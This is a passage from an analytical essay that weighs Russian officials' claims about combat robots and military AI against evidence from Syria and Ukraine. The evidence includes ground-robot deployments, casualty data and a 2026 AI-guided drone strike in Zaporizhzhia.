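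Russia's refusal to accept a rule requiring human control gives the replacement reading a little support, because a government certain that it would always keep people in control would give up little by accepting one. But the United States and Israel objected too, and a state may oppose a treaty because it expects its rivals to cheat or dislikes their definitions. Russian diplomats had given their own reason years earlier, warning that "hasty decisions" could hold back technology. Their promise of human control does not require a person to approve each attack, so the military could move from approval to supervision without breaking it.

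## How much official statements prove

Davydov's remark could be evidence of four things: what he believed, what the ARF or the MOD planned, what the Russian armed forces could do, and what Russia wanted other people to think. It is fairly good evidence of his beliefs. It is weaker evidence of plans, since an official may sincerely expect robots that nobody has funded, and almost no evidence of what Russian robots could do in 2020, since a ministry may plan for robots that Russian factories cannot build. It is harder to tell whether he also wanted to impress anyone.

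### What Davydov believed and what the ARF planned

Davydov probably meant what he said, since his director and his foundation had said similar things for years. But enthusiasm for robots helps the ARF justify projects like the Marker, so he had reason to make the forecast even if he had doubts. A warning from him that robots would disappoint would have been more informative, because it would have gone against his employer's interest.

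A sincere forecast may also be wrong because the forecaster doesn't understand the technology. On the first page of their study, Edmonds and colleagues caution that many of their sources on AI "do not necessarily understand" it. They asked CNA's specialists in AI and autonomy to help assess the technical significance of what they read. They also say that they relied more on Russian news reports for their work on the military than for their work on the government, for which many official documents were available. The caveat therefore applies most to the military part of the study, which quotes Davydov.

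Davydov helped to run a foundation that develops robots, and presumably knew more about them than most politicians. Still, his position does not prove his technical claim that robots are faster and more accurate than people. Senior Russians who would have had to act on such claims could not always check them. Bendett wrote in 2023 that key decision-makers were unprepared to introduce systems with AI, and called this a serious management threat.

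Davydov's remark about robots replacing soldiers is evidence of the ARF's plans but of little else, because the foundation neither sets the MOD's doctrine nor buys its weapons. His more modest prediction that the Marker project would end with five robotic platforms held up better. By early 2023 there were apparently five, according to Bendett's article for the Modern War Institute. The ARF was running that project and could make the prediction come true, but it did not control the generals, budgets and factories that would determine whether robots replaced soldiers.

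### What Russia told different audiences

Nadibaidze found that Russia told the United Nations lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. In 2021, however, Shoigu announced that Russia had begun producing combat robots that could fight autonomously. Nadibaidze calls this a contradiction between statements to international and domestic audiences, and takes it as a sign that Russians were still debating autonomy.

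The apparent conflict could also mean that each speaker said what suited his audience. Diplomats who oppose new rules have an easier case if there is nothing yet to regulate, while a defence minister at home looks better if his army has the latest weapons. The two statements may also conflict less directly than they seem to. Nadibaidze's source for the diplomats' claim dates from 2018, three years before Shoigu spoke, and Shoigu may have used "autonomous" as loosely as his ministry's working definition does. But when Nadibaidze surveyed Russian robots, she found that most were still in development and that people remotely operated those in use. An analyst who took Shoigu's announcement as evidence of what the army had in 2021 would have been misled, whatever Shoigu meant.

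Combat robots were also useful to Russia as symbols. Nadibaidze quotes Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, who described them as a symbol of the armed forces' renaissance, "a promising export product" and a challenge to American technological leadership. In 2021 Russia put the Marker robot on a postage stamp. None of this shows that Davydov was trying to impress foreigners, since he was talking to a Russian news agency and the remark spread abroad largely through Western writers. But a state news agency looking for good news about Russian technology would have been glad to print it.

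### The missing drones of 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave analysts their first chance to compare years of statements with a large war. Russian columns were driving into ambushes that small reconnaissance drones should have spotted, as they had in a decade of operations and exercises. Bendett's *Where Are Russia's Drones?* (Defense One, 2022), written within days of the invasion, offers several explanations for the drones' apparent absence. Ukrainian air defences and jamming might have kept them away, and the MOD had only recently cleared the purchase of larger models. The drones might also have been there without anyone filming them, since most were small enough to "disappear" at their usual height of a mile or more.

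Bendett was blunter with the New York Times. *Over Ukraine, Lumbering Turkish-Made Drones Are an Ominous Sign for Russia* (Schmitt and Philipps, 2022) quotes him on the assumption that Russia would use its many drones for strikes: "That assumption has been completely undone." In April, in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War*, he added that the invasion and the resulting sanctions had halted several Russian AI efforts and that specialists had left the country.

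Bendett (2022) reported in *To Robot or Not to Robot?* that by the end of June Russian drones were flying almost around the clock, finding targets and directing artillery much as the army had practised before the war. The absence of drones in March had therefore also been a poor guide to whether Russian talk about them was empty.

That article is the best defence of the way analysts had used Russian sources. Bendett admitted that some announcements had been "hyperbolic", and that few of the dozens of robotics projects the MOD funded had reached serious testing. He also noted that in Russian media reports of military exercises, the drones always found the enemy, who were often mere "saboteurs" and rarely tried to jam the drones or shoot them down. Even so, he argued, analysts had understood the military's "commitment to robotics and autonomy". This is a fair claim about what Russia intended,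 and it would hold even if most of the robots had failed. It therefore doesn't defend anyone who had used the statements to judge how well the robots worked.

In 2023 Bendett went a little further, writing that because much of the work was opaque and classified, public statements had driven an impression of a Russian military "on the technological ascendancy" before the invasion. He meant the statements cited in that article, including Davydov's. He did not single out Davydov's remark or withdraw it, but he had done more than anyone to make it known in the West, and he was now saying that such statements had made Russia look stronger than it was. In his 2024 report for CNAS, he warned of "a significant gap" between Russia's claims about its military capabilities and what it could do, and he expected the same to be true of AI.

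### When a statement deserves more weight

Analysts can't simply ignore what officials say, because the MOD's 2014 robotics programme is classified and, according to the CNAS report, Russia has published less since the invasion. Bendett argues in the report for using speeches and journals because they show what the Russians emphasise in their research. Davydov's remark is suitable for that modest use.

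Statements are stronger evidence when people with different employers and interests make them independently, so Davydov's repetition of his own director's view adds little. They are also stronger when the speaker has something to lose by making them. Davydov risked little, because he gave no date or number that anyone could later hold him to. The MOD had more to lose by admitting that its Uran-9 robot, which it had shown off at parades, was not ready for combat, and this is a good reason to believe the admission.

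Money, tests and deployments are the best support for an official statement. Ukraine's government also makes ambitious statements about robots, including a plan for them to replace up to 30 percent of its personnel on the hardest sections of the front by the end of 2026. The Insider's *Robots in arms* gives figures that lend these statements some support. Ukrainian ground robots completed about 2,900 missions in November 2025 and more than 10,000 in April 2026, and the defence ministry planned to contract 25,000 robots in the first half of that year, twice as many as in all of 2025. The numbers come from the Ukrainian side, and the 30 percent plan may still fail, but outsiders can follow its progress.

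Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) reports that Russia plans to increase the number of operators in its unmanned forces to 101,000 and then to 165,500 by the end of 2026, with some training specifically on ground robots. These plans fit Grigoryev's forecast of a war of operators better than the idea of an army without people.

### Ground robots from Syria to Ukraine

The MOD's goal of making 30 percent of combat power robotic by 2025 is hard to check, even though the deadline has passed. "Combat power" has no obvious unit, and the goal, as Nadibaidze reports it, also counted systems that were only partially autonomous. With enough small drones in the air, the ministry could perhaps say that it had succeeded. On the ground, where Davydov's soldiers would mostly be fighting, nothing in the public record comes close to the goal.

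The Uran-9 shows how wide the gap could be. Russia unveiled the robot, armed with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and flamethrowers, in 2016 and took it to Syria in 2018. Ukrainska Pravda reports that in built-up areas operators could control it from no more than 300 to 500 metres away, and that the link dropped out for anything from a minute to an hour and a half. The running gear and weapons often malfunctioned, and the optics gave a poor view of targets. The platoon waiting 200 metres from the two-storey house would have been close enough to control the robot, but could have lost contact with it for an hour in the middle of the attack. The Russians themselves concluded that such robots would be unable to carry out combat missions for another 10 to 15 years.

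All this happened before Davydov said that robots can act faster and more accurately than people. He may have been thinking of later machines, but the best-known Russian trial had produced evidence against his claim.

The MOD bought some Uran-9s anyway in 2021 and showed them in the Zapad exercise that September. Sources disagree about what happened to them next. Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, reports that Russia had not deployed the robot in Ukraine, and Ukrainska Pravda lists it among pre-war designs that have disappeared from view. But UNITED24 Media's *Russia floods front lines in Ukraine with 20 types of ground robots*, which summarises research by the Ukrainian group StateWatch, says that the Uran-9 and the Marker are now in operational use at the front. Even that article says the Russians use their ground robots mainly for supply, evacuation, reconnaissance and fire support.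 Of these, only fire support is a fighting role, and it supports infantry without replacing it.

Popular Science's *Russia’s Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech*, written before the invasion, says that the ARF never designed the Marker for combat and had just finished its research on it. In tests the robot had crossed forest to a chosen destination and patrolled a spaceport by itself. But in February 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, the former deputy prime minister who had initiated the ARF, announced that several Markers had reached the Donbas and would receive anti-tank weapons. Army Recognition's *Four Russian Marker combat UGVs arrive in Donbas for operational testing* puts the number at four.

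Rogozin no longer held a government post. Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* reports that he was leading a volunteer group called the Tsar's Wolves. Bendett thought the deployment might have had more to do with "a crafty former bureaucrat with the right connections" than with a real test by the Ministry of Defense, and he expected four or five robots to make little difference. The Marker's publicized arrival in Ukraine is therefore weak evidence that the ministry had decided to use it.

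Most of the ground robots that the Russians now use came from outside the ARF and the MOD. Volunteers in the Siberian city of Ulan-Ude created the Kurier, a small tracked vehicle and one of the most common, and later handed production to a company. European Security & Defence's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024) describes many such projects by volunteers and start-ups with no official connection to the MOD or the defence industry. Davydov was right that more robots were coming, but a reader who followed only the ARF and the MOD would have missed the people who built many of them.

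Even these robots have replaced few soldiers. Internal Russian military documents obtained by Ukrainska Pravda describe overheating, failing batteries and trouble in the rain. One gives an average distance of 3 km a week for a ground robot, which suggests work in the rear. The robots depended on Starlink satellite terminals until February 2026, when most Russian units lost access and had to go back to radio. In a few cases, the operator now sits in the robot and drives it. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports a sharp increase in Russian use during the winter of 2025, but a Ukrainian commander who has faced the robots told Ukrainska Pravda that Russia's use still appeared experimental.

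Davydov's argument assumed that an army that could save its soldiers by using robots would want to do so. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, has complained that commanders are afraid of losing such expensive equipment. According to The Insider, they find it easier to risk a soldier's life. The Insider calculates that the payment Russia owes when a soldier dies would buy 15 to 17 Kurier robot chassis, but the commander at the front doesn't make that payment and may struggle to replace a lost robot.

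Russian losses do not suggest that machines have taken over the most dangerous work. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian General Staff count of 42,860 Russian casualties in July 2026, up from 26,090 in February. This is one side's estimate of the other's losses, and casualties also depend on how hard an army attacks. But Russia was still sending large numbers of people into the fighting six years after Davydov's forecast.

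### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Russia has gone much further with autonomy in the air. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian investigators, commanders and drone experts, people programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall on the way.

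Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the group of about six that included this one sent no radio signals. That is good evidence that nobody was steering them, but it does not show that they chose their targets, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, and terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course. The strongest evidence is the code, which they say showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

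Outsiders depend on Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, for information about the code. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the modules were its own. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

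How autonomous the drone was depends on what counts as its target. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls it fully autonomous. By the American definition, it was only semi-autonomous if its target was the gas station, which people had selected, but autonomous if its target was a propane tank, which the software had selected. The human choice of the gas station fits Davydov's words that a person "will set the task", but the drone had no radio link, so nobody could have called it back.

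Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study published in October 2026, states that "no fully autonomous drones are known so far". This seems to conflict with the Zaporizhzhia findings, unless Kontur does not count a drone as fully autonomous when people have chosen its destination. Kontur reports that many Russian drones have some autonomy, most often software that recognises targets or guides the final approach. It identified 106 companies and institutions in Russia's AI industry, 34 of which develop AI for drones, ground robots and other weapons. These counts are better evidence of a broad effort than any interview, but they do not show how many of the products work. Kontur also found that the industry depends heavily on imported chips, and it found no recorded use of the drone swarms that Rostec's companies are working on.

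Analysts disagree about how impressive Russia's military AI is. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, argues that Russia has become a leader in applying machine learning to war by investing in narrow uses, despite lagging in the most advanced AI models. Nadibaidze is more reserved in a November interview, Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026). She thinks that the "killer robot" label misses what matters about the strike, and that Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat. She also advises reading Russian military journals and state media cautiously. The strike shows why other evidence matters, since investigators learned about the system from wreckage and code without needing a Russian official to announce it.

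The strike is only partly relevant as a test of Davydov's forecast. It bears on his expectation that machines would do more of the work, because a drone that finds its own target does not need a pilot, and drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. But Davydov spoke of living fighters in general, and a single flight to a gas station does not show that machines can do most of what infantry do, such as searching houses and holding trenches. The strike also does not support his claim that robots are more accurate and selective, since the drone hit a wall and killed three civilians at a civilian site.

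Success in the air doesn't transfer easily to the ground. A drone can fly over most obstacles, but a ground robot has to find a way through rubble, mud and ditches. RAND points out that wheels and tracks limit where such robots can go, and that they would need a great deal of computing power to drive themselves across a battlefield. Carrying that power on board makes the robot more expensive, while supplying it from a distance makes the robot depend again on a vulnerable radio link. RAND therefore expects ground robots to support infantry for the foreseeable future. Davydov said "gradually" and gave no date, so neither this delay nor any setback so far can prove him wrong.
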